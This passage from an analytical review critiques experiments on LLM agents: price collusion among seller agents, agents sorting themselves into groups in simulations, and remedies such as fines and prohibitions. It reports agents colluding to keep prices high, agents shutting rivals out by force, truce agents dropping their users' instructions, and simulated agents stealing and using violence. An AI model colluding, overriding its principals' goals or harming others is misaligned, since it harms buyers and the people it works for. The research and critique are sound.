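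The pair with unequal data may not have been colluding either. In the run the paper describes, the seller without its rival's prices chose 1.60 in the second round and later kept to it. The best reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, and the average of those two prices is 6% above the competitive price, close to the reported 7%. The better-informed seller undercut its rival, as the theory predicts.

However, at a δ of 0.95, collusion should survive even if a seller notices only one in 25 price cuts. A seller at the monopoly price would see its share of buyers fall from 36% to 22% when its rival cut its price to 1.66, which would strongly suggest a cut. The LLM seller apparently didn't use the information it had. Testing a market in which neither seller sees the other's prices would help separate the effect of having less information from the effect of having unequal information.

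The comparison has a further problem for the Q-learners, because two of them trained together before one met an LLM. Calvano and colleagues had found that trained Q-learners mostly stop colluding against any opponent they didn't train with, even another Q-learner. The 2% with a frozen Q-learner could reflect an unfamiliar opponent more than incompatible algorithms. None of the ten conditions pairs two Q-learners, so the reader can't tell how well they colluded with their training partners. With the published exploration setting, each would have made only about 250 random choices during training, compared with about 250,000 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. The published price for each of these pairs is also on the low side, because it is the lower of the two final prices.

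Model size made little difference to the final price, although the pair of one larger and one smaller model took more than twice as long to settle. The experimenters describe the larger model as the leader because it kept a steady price while the smaller one tried different prices. By the end of a typical run, however, the larger model charged 1.75 and the smaller one 1.80. At those prices, the demand formula implies that the larger model earned about 15% more per round.

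### When a lower price means more successful collusion

The experimenters repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, running each market five times. They report that the pattern held, and it did hold for prices. The last two columns below show profits and buyers' surplus calculated from the average prices, assuming both sellers charged the average.

| GPT-5-mini sellers | Average price | Rise over competition | Profit-gain index | Buyers' surplus |
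|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.31 | 57% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| One without rival's prices | 2.09 | 42% | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | 36% | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Two impatient | 1.05 | −29% | −1.75 | 1.13 |

The two patient sellers priced so far above the monopoly price of 1.93 that they earned little more than they would have by competing. Replacing one of them with an impatient seller lowered the price, which helped buyers, but it also raised the pair's joint profit nearly to the maximum, so this kind of "fragility" would benefit firms too.

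The impatient pair isn't competitive in the usual sense either. If its rival charges 1.05, a seller would maximise its profit for the round by charging about 1.33, which would more than triple its earnings. These agents were instructed to maximise immediate profit, but they priced almost at cost. Experimenters therefore have to measure how a δ in the prompt affects each model.

### Who leads and who profits among unlike models

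Lee used the design with both comparisons in markets of four sellers. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set as low as possible: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee ran each of eleven compositions 20 times, with 200 rounds per run and the same rules and prompt throughout. In the two-model markets, each model ran two of the four sellers.

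| Market | Mean profit-gain index | Average of the models' own markets | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
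| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits. Profits were higher than the average of the uniform markets in all three pairings with Gemini and lower in the other three. The evidence for any single pairing is weak, since none of the seven effects (six pairings and the market with all four models) remained significant in Lee's main test after he corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the second ten. The drop in the four-model market is the most reliable result, because it was nearly the same in both sets of runs.

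Lee attributes the pattern to the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini sellers changed their prices in only 8% of rounds and Claude sellers in only 3%. A market with Gemini starts at a higher price and so tends to settle at a higher one. GPT sellers never stopped adjusting, and two of them were enough to keep almost any market from settling.

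The explanation is plausible and would be easy to test directly. An experimenter could make Gemini open at 1.50 and change nothing else. If the market then froze at a low price, the opening price would be the cause.

The freezing also raises doubts about whether these sellers were colluding in Calvano and colleagues' sense. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. These cuts happened without intervention, and many may have been tiny, so forcing a cut of a fixed size would be a fairer test. But on this evidence, inertia explains the high prices at least as well as fear of retaliation does.

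High-priced sellers rarely responded, so their rivals could profit from them. In markets of Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had an index of 0.59, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, but in his figures for that market Claude (0.16) is slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

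An authority that looked for the most profitable seller would therefore often find one that had followed another seller's price increase. If it instead punished the seller that led the increase, it would usually punish the one that gained less.

Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model. His uniform markets support this for one prompt, one market and one reasoning setting. The mixed markets limit the claim, since DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.24 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers and 0.87 in markets with Gemini sellers.

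### The same model in different software

*How language model agents reshape price competition* changes how the owner connects the model to the market. Its sellers offer identical goods, and the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. "Direct" sellers (this report's label) see their own and their rival's prices from recent rounds and set a price each round. "Periodic" sellers see a summary of their own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds they set the probabilities that a program uses to draw prices from a list.

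Two direct sellers kept prices so high that buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% when there were two periodic sellers. The paper's account of the experiments makes clear that periodic sellers didn't see their rivals' prices, although another passage describes those prices as visible in the competitive set-up.

To find out which part of the software mattered, the experimenters returned to the logit duopoly and changed one feature at a time, with five runs each. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when sellers set probabilities instead of naming a price. They fell to about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels when the rival's price was hidden, and also when a summary replaced the round-by-round record. With all the changes together, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

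So the two seemingly different kinds of agent differed mainly in the information they received. Where a platform controls that information, a regulator could change it without changing the firms' software.

Mixed pairs again produced a high-priced seller and a rival that profited from it. In one run, a direct seller faced a seller that worked from a summary and set its probabilities every round. Both could see prices. In the last 100 rounds, the direct seller always charged the highest permitted price. Its rival matched that price in two thirds of rounds, selling to half the buyers, and charged one step less in the other third, selling to all of them. The rival earned about two thirds of the profit as a result. When the experimenters hid the direct seller's price from the rival, the average price fell by more than a quarter, but the rival's share of the profit rose to 71%.

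These were single runs, and others came out differently. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, a direct seller faced a seller that also named one price but worked from a summary, and the summary seller took 86% of the late profit. In the same matchup with GPT-5.6 Terra and moderate reasoning, the direct seller took 96%. The number of sellers had no clear effect. Three direct sellers kept undercutting each other and then raising prices again, while four settled at the highest permitted price. This differs from the decline that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found with four and five sellers, but one run of each size isn't enough to overturn that finding.

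The experiments also suggest why a firm might adopt an LLM seller even without collusion. Against four older learning algorithms, periodic sellers earned 71% to 72% of the joint profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning.

High prices can also arise without a language model. The experimenters matched seven older algorithms with each other and themselves for ten million rounds. One of them, UCB, favours prices whose profit might still turn out to be high. Two UCB sellers stayed near the highest permitted price, while 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended at competitive prices. The rules were the same in every pairing, so the difference came from the algorithms and how they combined.

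### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic, whose pricing game varied the channels between sellers, varied the model in an experiment on shared software. Three copies of one model worked for four hours on the same Python program. Each was told to convert it to a different language, so at most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

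A run counted as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. The instructions and time limit were the same, and with 120 runs per model, the gap is too large to be due to chance, so the difference has to come from the models. The experiment doesn't show which change in training was responsible, because the two generations differ in many ways.

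However, all the models came into conflict, including Mythos 5. The experimenters had given the agents incompatible goals and no warning about each other. This suggests that the instructions caused the conflict and the model largely determined how it ended. Three copies with compatible goals would be a useful control, since any remaining conflict would have to come from something other than incompatible goals.

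The final outcome also doesn't show how the agents reached it. In many runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later reversed this, and the run ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and both Mythos models usually settled within two hours, but a check after a few minutes might have ranked them differently. Anthropic notes that its more capable models were not strictly better at settling such conflicts.

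A truce isn't always what the users wanted. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language, and the losing agents stopped following their instructions. Whether this was good judgement or disobedience depends on whether the three users would have accepted this way of deciding.

### Peaceful agents in mixed company

All three agents in Anthropic's experiment ran on the same model, so it can't show how a model behaves among agents running on other models. In *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, Desmarais reports that the American company Emergence AI tested this with simulated societies of ten agents. Four societies each ran on one model, and a fifth mixed the models. The rules forbade theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. Agents had to earn energy to survive, and the community's council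 could also vote to kill them.

| Society | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 183 in four days | All died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | More than 680 in 15 days | Crime was still rising at the end |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Claude | 0 | All survived |
| Mixed | 352 | Crime levelled off after seven had died |

The totals are hard to compare because the societies lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's and Gemini's agents committed crimes at nearly the same rate, about 46 and 45 a day. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed few crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, so their low count doesn't indicate a healthy society.

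The Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed some in the mixed society. Emergence AI calls this "normative drift" and suggests that an agent's safety may depend on the agents around it. The all-Claude society may never have produced the situations in which Claude agents steal or fight, so its record of zero crimes was weak evidence of how they would behave in those situations.

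Changing an agent's neighbours also changes other conditions that could affect its behaviour. The Claude agents may have copied their neighbours, retaliated against them, or run short of energy because others had taken it. Only copying would be drift in the norms they followed. Desmarais gives no count of their crimes, so it is unclear whether there were a few incidents or a general change in behaviour.

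Each society ran once, and the figures are the company's own. In Lee's markets, runs with identical sellers sometimes ended near the monopoly price and sometimes near the competitive one, so a single run of each society is a weak basis for ranking models. A stronger test would repeat the mixed society many times and add a society of only Claude agents with equally scarce energy. If the Claude agents stole there too, scarcity would be enough to explain the crimes. If they stole only among other models, the experimenters could replace those models with scripted thieves to see whether being robbed is enough to make Claude agents steal.

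## Testing whether language-model agents sort themselves by group

Agents can sort themselves by moving, as on Schelling's board, or by choosing whom to link to. With LLM agents, the code around the model still makes some of the decisions. If the code makes the important ones, a segregated outcome is weak evidence about the model.

### Schelling's board with a language model

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) simulated about 320 agents on a board of 400 squares. Each agent wants at least 70% of its neighbours to belong to its own group. All but one of the agents recognise their own group by comparing codes. The remaining agent passes its neighbours' descriptions to a Qwen model, whose only task is to classify each neighbour as similar or different. The description is "Sky is beautiful" for one group and "Fire is beautiful" for the other, and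 the prompt states which colour the agent likes. Ordinary code then works out whether the agent is content and, if it isn't, moves it to a random empty square.

The share of contented agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1 within 60 steps, with or without the LLM. Blando and colleagues conclude that the LLM left the dynamics unchanged, but their test was very unlikely to detect a change and would probably have given the same result for an agent that classified its neighbours at random. A move by one agent affects at most 17 agents (itself, eight old neighbours and eight new ones), or 5% of the population, and the analysis allowed confidence intervals up to 0.1 wide.

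Their preliminary checks are more useful. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, misjudged some messages and got stuck on others. When the 2-billion-parameter model played an agent that likes red, it judged a neighbour to be similar even though that neighbour had praised the sky and not the fire. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters made no mistakes. A population of small models might therefore segregate less than Schelling's agents only because the models misjudge their neighbours. Just one agent used an LLM because the simulation is much slower with one. Twenty runs took about two seconds without the LLM and two and a half hours with it.

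Wei and colleagues, whose canal simulation appeared earlier, had four LLM agents turn a plain-language request into a simulation design, write the code, run it and analyse the results. In their version of Schelling's model, the dissimilarity index rose from 0.29 to 0.74 and the mean share of like neighbours from 0.53 to 0.75. The index's starting value is about what random placement gives when districts hold seven or eight agents.

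The rise is large, but its cause is unclear. Agents move when their share of like neighbours falls below a threshold, and Wei and colleagues don't report what, if anything, the LLM decides. The procedure also favours the expected result. One LLM agent compares the results with the trends in the design, and if they don't match, another changes the settings or prompts and the simulation runs again, up to ten times. Since the design was a reconstruction of Schelling's model, this in effect meant rerunning the simulation if segregation didn't appear. The experiment shows that the software can build a working Schelling model, which is what Wei and colleagues set out to show, but it is not evidence that LLM agents tend to segregate.

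In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let an LLM decide whether each agent stays or moves. They put 810 agents on a board of 900 squares and tried three LLMs. Each LLM's results matched those of the coded rule almost as closely as separate runs of the rule matched each other. But the score for this match combines only two numbers, how many agents were content at the start and how many were content at the end. Neither measures segregation directly, and the first depends on the random starting positions because it is taken before any agent has made a decision.

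In a second test, the prompt also described the neighbourhood in words and gave each agent a moving cost and a degree of patience. All the agents were content by step 18 instead of step 12, and the final pattern was the same. Agents told about a moving cost should move less readily, so the delay shows that the prompt affected their decisions.

### LLM households in Chicago

Zhang and colleagues also simulated Chicago, with 19,235 agents that each represented about 138 residents. They placed the agents according to the 2010 census, then moved 15% of households at random, which lowered the dissimilarity index between Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716. They then used an LLM, DeepSeek-V3, to decide whether each type of household was content and, if not, which neighbourhood it should move to. After 15 steps, the index had risen to 0.782.

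For comparison, five coded rules ran on the same map with the same limits on how many households could move.

| What decides the moves | Final Black–White index |
|---|---|
| Random reassignment | About 0.05 |
| One threshold of one half, random destination | 0.743 |
| LLM | 0.782 |
| One threshold of one half, best destination nearby | 0.788 |
| Weighted score for each neighbourhood | 0.839 |
| A separate threshold for each group | 0.875 |
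| 2010 census | 0.835 |

LLM households end at 0.782, almost the same as the 0.788 for households that follow the simple threshold rule and move to the best nearby destination. The choice of rule makes a much larger difference than replacing that rule with an LLM, so the higher rule-based result of 0.875 doesn't show that LLM households segregate less than rule-following ones in general.

The LLM households did stand out in two other ways. Their Asian–White index ended at 0.435, against 0.434 in the census, while the two rules that reached the Black–White target overshot the Asian–White one. The number of LLM households that moved also fell from about 1,050 in the first step to about 250 in the last, whereas under every rule the number of moves stayed at the permitted maximum. The limits were the same for all, so this difference must come from how the households decided.

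The amount of segregation depended heavily on the code, which caps how many households of each race can move and how many can enter a neighbourhood. It also rules out some destinations where the household's own race already exceeds a ceiling. Without these constraints, segregation exceeded the census values. Whether segregation rose or fell depended on what the prompt said about race. In a test area of 218 neighbourhoods, the Black–White index normally rose by 0.110, but it fell by 0.033 when the prompt left race out.

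Zhang and colleagues give the LLM an ideal own-group share for each type of household, along with weights for seven factors such as safety and schools. These numbers come from published studies of human preferences. Their claim that differences in preference between the groups arose without any hand-coded preference rule is therefore doubtful. In one explanation that the paper quotes, a White household complains that the share of White residents is "below preferred threshold".

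The race-blind test can't show whether the preference comes from the prompt or the model, because a household that doesn't know the groups can't act on an ideal own-group share. A better test would keep the racial information and swap the ideal shares between groups. If the households followed the swapped shares, the preference would come from the prompt, and if they kept to the old pattern, it would come from the model.

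### Agents that choose their own links

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) gave their agents no preferences. They grew networks from 4 members to 350 by adding one agent at a time. In each newcomer's prompt, they told it that it was joining a social network and gave it one fact about itself, such as that it was liberal. They then listed 50 random members with their names, numbers of connections and the same kind of fact, and asked the newcomer to choose three of them.

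When the list showed only each member's name and number of connections, newcomers mostly chose the best-connected members. Adding an attribute to the list made them favour members of their own group, often over better-connected ones.

| Attribute | Labels | Sorting, averaged over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | Liberal, conservative | Strongest |
| Age | Under 30, 30 or over | Intermediate |
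| Ethnicity | Western, non-Western | Intermediate |
| Socio-economic status | Professional, working class | Intermediate |
| Religious practice | Practising, non-practising | Intermediate |
| Education | College degree, no degree | Weak |
| Gender | Female, male | Weak |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert report assortativity coefficients above 0.95 for political orientation. With two groups of equal size, a coefficient of 0.95 means that 97.5% of links are within a group. GPT-4o Mini agents sorted almost completely on almost every attribute, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents sorted strongly by politics but only weakly by gender. Describing LLM agents in general as homophilous would therefore hide large differences between models and between attributes.

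Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that shared values divide these networks much more than shared status does, but their results support this only for politics. The effect of religious practice, the other value in the comparison, did not differ significantly from the effects of age, ethnicity or socio-economic status. They dropped a third value, interests, because its results were so inconsistent.

The word "emergence" in the title also suggests more of a group effect than the design allows. In Schelling's model, each move can make other agents want to move, whereas agents here never cut or reconsider a link. Each newcomer chooses from a list of randomly sampled members, so the share of links within groups is roughly the probability that a single newcomer picks a member of its own group. An investigator could estimate that probability by showing one agent many such lists, without growing a network.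 The strong sorting therefore reflects an equally strong disposition in the individual agent.

### Why women received more links

The sorting was uneven for some attributes. Agents without a college degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose them, and non-practising agents likewise chose practising ones more often than the reverse. The imbalance was especially clear for gender, with links from women to women making up about 45% of the total and links from men to men about 25%.

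When half the newcomers were women, the women chose other women about 90% of the time, while the men chose each gender equally often. This could be because only women preferred their own gender, or because both genders did so equally and all newcomers also leaned towards women. For example, suppose every newcomer would choose women 70% of the time if its own gender had no effect. If each then shifts 20 percentage points towards its own gender, women choose women 90% of the time and men choose them 50% of the time, as observed.

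Testing a newcomer with no stated gender would help decide between these explanations. The newcomer should choose women about 70% of the time if all agents favor women, and about 50% if they don't.

With three links per newcomer, the figures above imply that women end up with about 7.2 connections on average and men with 4.8. Newcomers see how many connections each member has, and the models more often choose well-connected members, so a small initial lean towards women could grow. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert confirm that the groups that attracted more links ended up better connected, but they don't separate the initial lean from this feedback. An experimenter could separate them by showing the same number of connections for everyone.

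### Labels, names and remembered studies

A newcomer that has to pick three of 50 strangers has almost no information about them except their popularity and the one label in the prompt, so it may match the label simply because the label is there. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also chose their attributes partly by asking LLMs which ones people usually consider when looking for similar others, so they tested the attributes most likely to produce sorting.

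The simplest control is to use labels without social meaning, such as "Group K" and "Group Z". If agents sort by these as strongly as by politics, they are matching labels, but if the sorting disappears, the meaning of the labels matters. The experimenter could also hide the political label among ten other facts, or replace it with a few posts so that agents have to infer a member's politics. The models did not consistently sort by the discarded attribute, whose labels were "active" and "passive" engagement, so they probably don't match just any label.

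Names are another possible source of bias. De Marzo and colleagues found that LLMs prefer some randomly generated names to others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite this finding but did not control for it. They argue that sorting as strong as theirs must come mainly from the attributes. This is reasonable for the sorting itself, because a popular name attracts newcomers from both groups. If names have nothing to do with group membership, name preferences should weaken homophily, if they affect it at all.

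The asymmetries are more vulnerable to name effects. If several early members with attractive names happened to be women, women would collect more links in that network. Giving every member a new random name and shuffling the list before each choice would control for this. Some models also returned names that weren't on the list, which the program replaced with the listed name closest in spelling. This too should mostly add noise, since spelling is unrelated to group.

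Recall is harder to rule out. Schelling's model appears in many textbooks, and an LLM may recognise it and reproduce the segregation it usually leads to, much as Barrie and Törnberg suspected in the naming game. One control is to disguise the task, for example by turning households into programs that choose servers. A stricter control gives agents a threshold of one half and starts from a chequered board, where all of them should stay put. If agents move anyway, they are not just following their instructions and may be reproducing the known result.

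LLMs have also learned from text in which people sort themselves by politics, religion and class. This may be a problem for a researcher who uses LLM agents to find out why people segregate, because the agents may be repeating what people have already written about it. For someone running a platform full of such agents, the sorting is real regardless of where the agents learned it.

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, found that LLM agents' preferences depend on the kind of network. In friendship networks, the agents favoured similar people and friends of friends. In employment networks, they leaned towards dissimilar people with many connections. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told every newcomer that it was joining a social network, which may have prompted the homophily they measured. Repeating their experiment with the same agents and labels, but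 telling newcomers that they were joining a professional network, would test this.

### How linked agents come to be similar

In an existing network, linked agents may be similar because they chose similar partners (selection), became alike after linking (influence), or read the same material without affecting each other (shared exposure). Shared exposure is especially plausible for LLM agents, because two copies of one model that read the same news may well write nearly the same post.

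Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment rules out influence because an agent's label never changes and the model keeps no memory between choices. Real platforms do not rule it out. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) studied 33,299 accounts on Chirper.ai, a social network populated by LLM agents. Communities formed over time around a shared language, and among the English-speaking accounts they formed around similar content.

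The language clusters are probably not due to influence, since an account is unlikely to change its language because of a contact. They could still result from exposure, if the platform mostly shows each account posts in its own language. The clusters of similar content could come from any of the three, and the people who set up the accounts may also have given many of them similar interests. The same doubts would apply to clusters on Moltbook.

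Data collected over time can distinguish between the explanations. The next table compares pairs of agents that link, before and after they do so, to pairs that never link but see the same feed. The similarity scores are invented and range from 0 for unrelated posts to 1 for identical ones.

| Explanation (invented scores) | Linked pairs, before | Linked pairs, after | Unlinked pairs with the same feed, before | Unlinked pairs with the same feed, after |
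|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Influence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shared exposure | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Measuring only afterwards would give 0.60 for linked pairs in all three rows. The earlier measurement identifies selection, and the unlinked pairs distinguish influence from exposure. In practice, more than one of these explanations usually applies. Two agents may also link because both are already moving towards the same topic, which would look like influence. Experimenters who control the platform can avoid this problem by assigning some links at random.

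In the canal simulation, a map shows rebels clustered along the canal, and a time series helps explain why. Wei and colleagues fitted a straight line to the yearly rebellion rates in each kind of town. The rate started at about 0.46 beside the canal and 0.15 elsewhere, and rose by just over 0.01 a year in both, so the gap stayed at about 0.30 over 15 years. If the canal's continuing decay had created the cluster, the gap should have widened over time. The gap was there almost from the start, which suggests that something in the initial conditions, such as the kinds of jobs in each town, mattered more. However, a straight line can't rule out a sudden jump in the first year or two.

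Wei and colleagues also ran the simulation without its social network. Rebellion was higher at first than in the full simulation, which they attribute to random starting conditions, but later fell below it. This suggests that contact between agents helped rebellion spread. The reported comparison covers the whole population, so it doesn't show whether contact concentrated the rebels along the canal.

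### The same agents in a different setting

The number of candidates an agent sees can change the amount of sorting even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose an agent has to choose three candidates and always picks members of its own group when it can. If it sees 50 candidates from two equal groups, it will almost always find three of its own, and the assortativity coefficient is about 1. If it sees only four, it often finds just one or two of its own and has to fill the remaining places from the other group. On average, 65% of its links then stay within the group, which gives a coefficient of 0.29.

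Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used lists of 50 in all their tests with attributes, so the agents could nearly always act on their preferences. Shorter lists would probably have produced less sorting from the same models. They compared lists of 10 and 50 only when popularity was the only visible information, and the preference for well-connected members was clearer with the longer list. Repeating the comparison with political labels would show how much of the sorting depends on list length.

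In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested whether LLM agents would sort themselves on a platform that wasn't designed to push them apart. The agents could only post, repost and follow one another. They formed partisan clusters even without an algorithm designed to maximise engagement, and a few accounts received most of the attention. The platform was not neutral, though, because reposts influenced what other agents saw and whom they might then follow. The agents also had political personas, so the experiment can't show whether agents without them would form clusters.

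Zhang and colleagues simulated a discussion of the MeToo movement among 1,000 users, of whom 300 ran on an LLM and the rest followed simple rules for updating an opinion. They kept the same users but changed their feeds by showing them opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, or opening public spaces for discussion under a hashtag. All three changes made what users wrote less similar to what they read.

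Part of this effect may be automatic, because a user whose feed suddenly contains opposing views will read posts that differ from its own even if it keeps writing the same things. To find out whether the new feed affected the users themselves, the experimenters would need to compare their posts with those of the same users in a run where the feed didn't change. It would also help to let the rule-following majority influence the LLM users. In this simulation, the LLM users affected the majority's opinions but were not affected by them, so a small group of LLM users could hold its position however isolated it became.

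## Choosing a remedy and testing whether it removes the cause

One way to stop agents from colluding or segregating is to change the agents, by training them, rewriting their prompts or certifying them before use. Another is to change the interaction, for example by hiding information, closing a channel, fining certain behaviour or bringing in different sellers. Applying any of these remedies also tests what caused the behaviour, but the test is often a poor one.

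Suppose both sellers in the logit duopoly charge 1.70, either because each would punish the other for undercutting or because both misjudge demand. Three remedies should have the following effects.

| Remedy | Sellers that punish undercutting | Sellers that misjudge demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hide rivals' prices | Prices fall | No change |
| Supply accurate demand data | Little change | Prices fall |
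| Fine sellers for high prices | Prices fall | Prices fall |

A regulator who relies on fines may solve the problem without learning what caused it. This matters if the fines stop, or if the same agents move to a market without them.

### Firms that divided a market

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) documented a form of collusion in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, and other researchers later tested a remedy for it. The original experiment paired copies of the same model as firms in the two-good quantity market described earlier, where each firm makes one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The firms played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They could not communicate, and each saw only the last 15 rounds and its own notes.

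Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one good to itself, and buyers' surplus was 73% of the competitive level. If the two goods had equal output, each firm made about 62 units, close to the 60 a cartel would choose, and the profit-gain index was about 0.99. Firms that settle near 80 and 5 units also divide the market but, as calculated earlier, gain nothing from it.

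Lin and colleagues observed that firms never resumed making a good they had given up, and concluded that the firms expected retaliation. The incentives are consistent with this. A firm earning 1,800 a round from its own good could earn 200 more in one round by also making 20 units of the other. If its rival responded by competing permanently, the firm would then earn 356 less each round, so staying out is more profitable at any discount factor above 0.36. But a firm may also stay out because its notes describe the other good as unprofitable. Forcing one firm to make 20 units of its rival's good for a single round, as in the test for Q-learning sellers, would show whether the rival retaliates.

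### A prohibition compared with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put newer models into this market under three sets of rules. Under each set, they ran three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs 15 times each, for a total of 90 runs.

One condition had no rule against collusion. In another, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. It warned that decisions might be monitored but set no penalty. In the last condition, a program without an LLM monitored the firms' output for synchronised changes, unusually similar quantities, concentration and specialisation. It issued a warning for the first violation, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit for further violations, and finally a suspension of, for example, five rounds. Firms could earn relief through good behaviour, and they received a notice of their status every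 round.

The table gives the thresholds for the collusion tiers mentioned earlier and the share of runs in each tier.

| Tier | Excess specialisation, or excess concentration | No rule | Prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any excess | 11% | 11% | 48% |
| 2, moderate | Over 25%, or over 15% | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| 3, strong | Over 75%, or over 50% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 4, severe | Over 150%, or over 80% | 50% | 44% | 6% |

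A run also reaches the upper two tiers at somewhat lower values if both measures are high. The mean tier was 3.1 without a rule, 3.0 with the prohibition and 1.8 with sanctions. Sanctions lowered it for all six pairs, but the effect of the prohibition depended on the model. Under the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

The result is unsurprising given the size of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *S* is its cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, here 356 per firm per round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters collusion if the firm expects at least a 57% chance of being fined. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough. However, the threat alone did not make the firms comply, since the program issued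 427 fines and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

### Was the structure the cause?

The models and the market were the same in all three conditions, so the sanctions system caused the drop in the tier. This is an effect of interaction structure, but it doesn't show that structure caused the original market division. Losing all its profit would discourage a firm from specialising, whether it had first specialised to collude, to exploit its lower cost or by accident.

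It is also uncertain how much collusion there was to remove. The program punished specialisation and concentration, which are also what the tier measures. The notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities", and a firm could lower its tier by doing so without lowering any price.

The reported profits add to this doubt. Without a rule, the two firms together earned 79,829 per run, while competing firms together earn 2,889 per round. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than they would have by competing, and if they lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, they earned far less. Total profit fell to 66,815 under sanctions, partly because of the fines. Average prices and buyers' surplus in each condition would show whether buyers gained anything.

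Two more conditions would help identify the mechanism. The first would keep the status notices and the advice but drop the fines, to separate the effect of information from that of incentives. The second would stop the fines halfway through a run. If the firms then divided the market again, it would mean the fines had only suppressed their tendency to do so.

Fining specialisation also has a cost. If competing firms split each good evenly to avoid fines, 10 units of each good would move to the firm that pays 10 more per unit. That would waste 200 a round, or 7% of the firms' joint competitive profit, without lowering any price.

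### When an instruction is enough

*Institutional AI* treats the failure of the prohibition as evidence that written rules do not restrain agents under pressure to maximise profit. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that in the logit duopoly, an instruction to avoid collusion that did not explain how lowered the average price of patient GPT-5-mini sellers from 2.31 to 1.04, with five runs per condition.

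The effect of the instruction depended on what the sellers could see.

| Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the rival's prices | 2.31 | 1.04 | −1.27 |
| Only one sees them | 2.09 | 1.44 | −0.65 |

When only one seller could see its rival's prices, the instruction brought the average price close to the competitive price of 1.47. When both could, it pushed prices almost down to cost, and each seller earned about a tenth of its competitive profit. The experimenters point out that no firm would willingly add such an instruction to its prompt, and that a regulator could hardly check that it was there.

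GPT-5 Mini is the same model whose mean tier rose under the prohibition in the market with two goods, so its response to such instructions is not a fixed trait. The prohibition may be easier to follow when sellers set prices, because a seller can obey by charging less. With two goods, a firm has to work out how much specialisation is collusive, since some would occur under competition too. The prohibition also told firms to keep maximising their own profit. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving both markets the same instruction and adding a concrete target, such as a maximum price or a minimum output of each good.

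### A warning, hidden damages and a random competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in one market. Garra gave the DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers the two prompt wordings from Fish and colleagues and ran each combination seven times.

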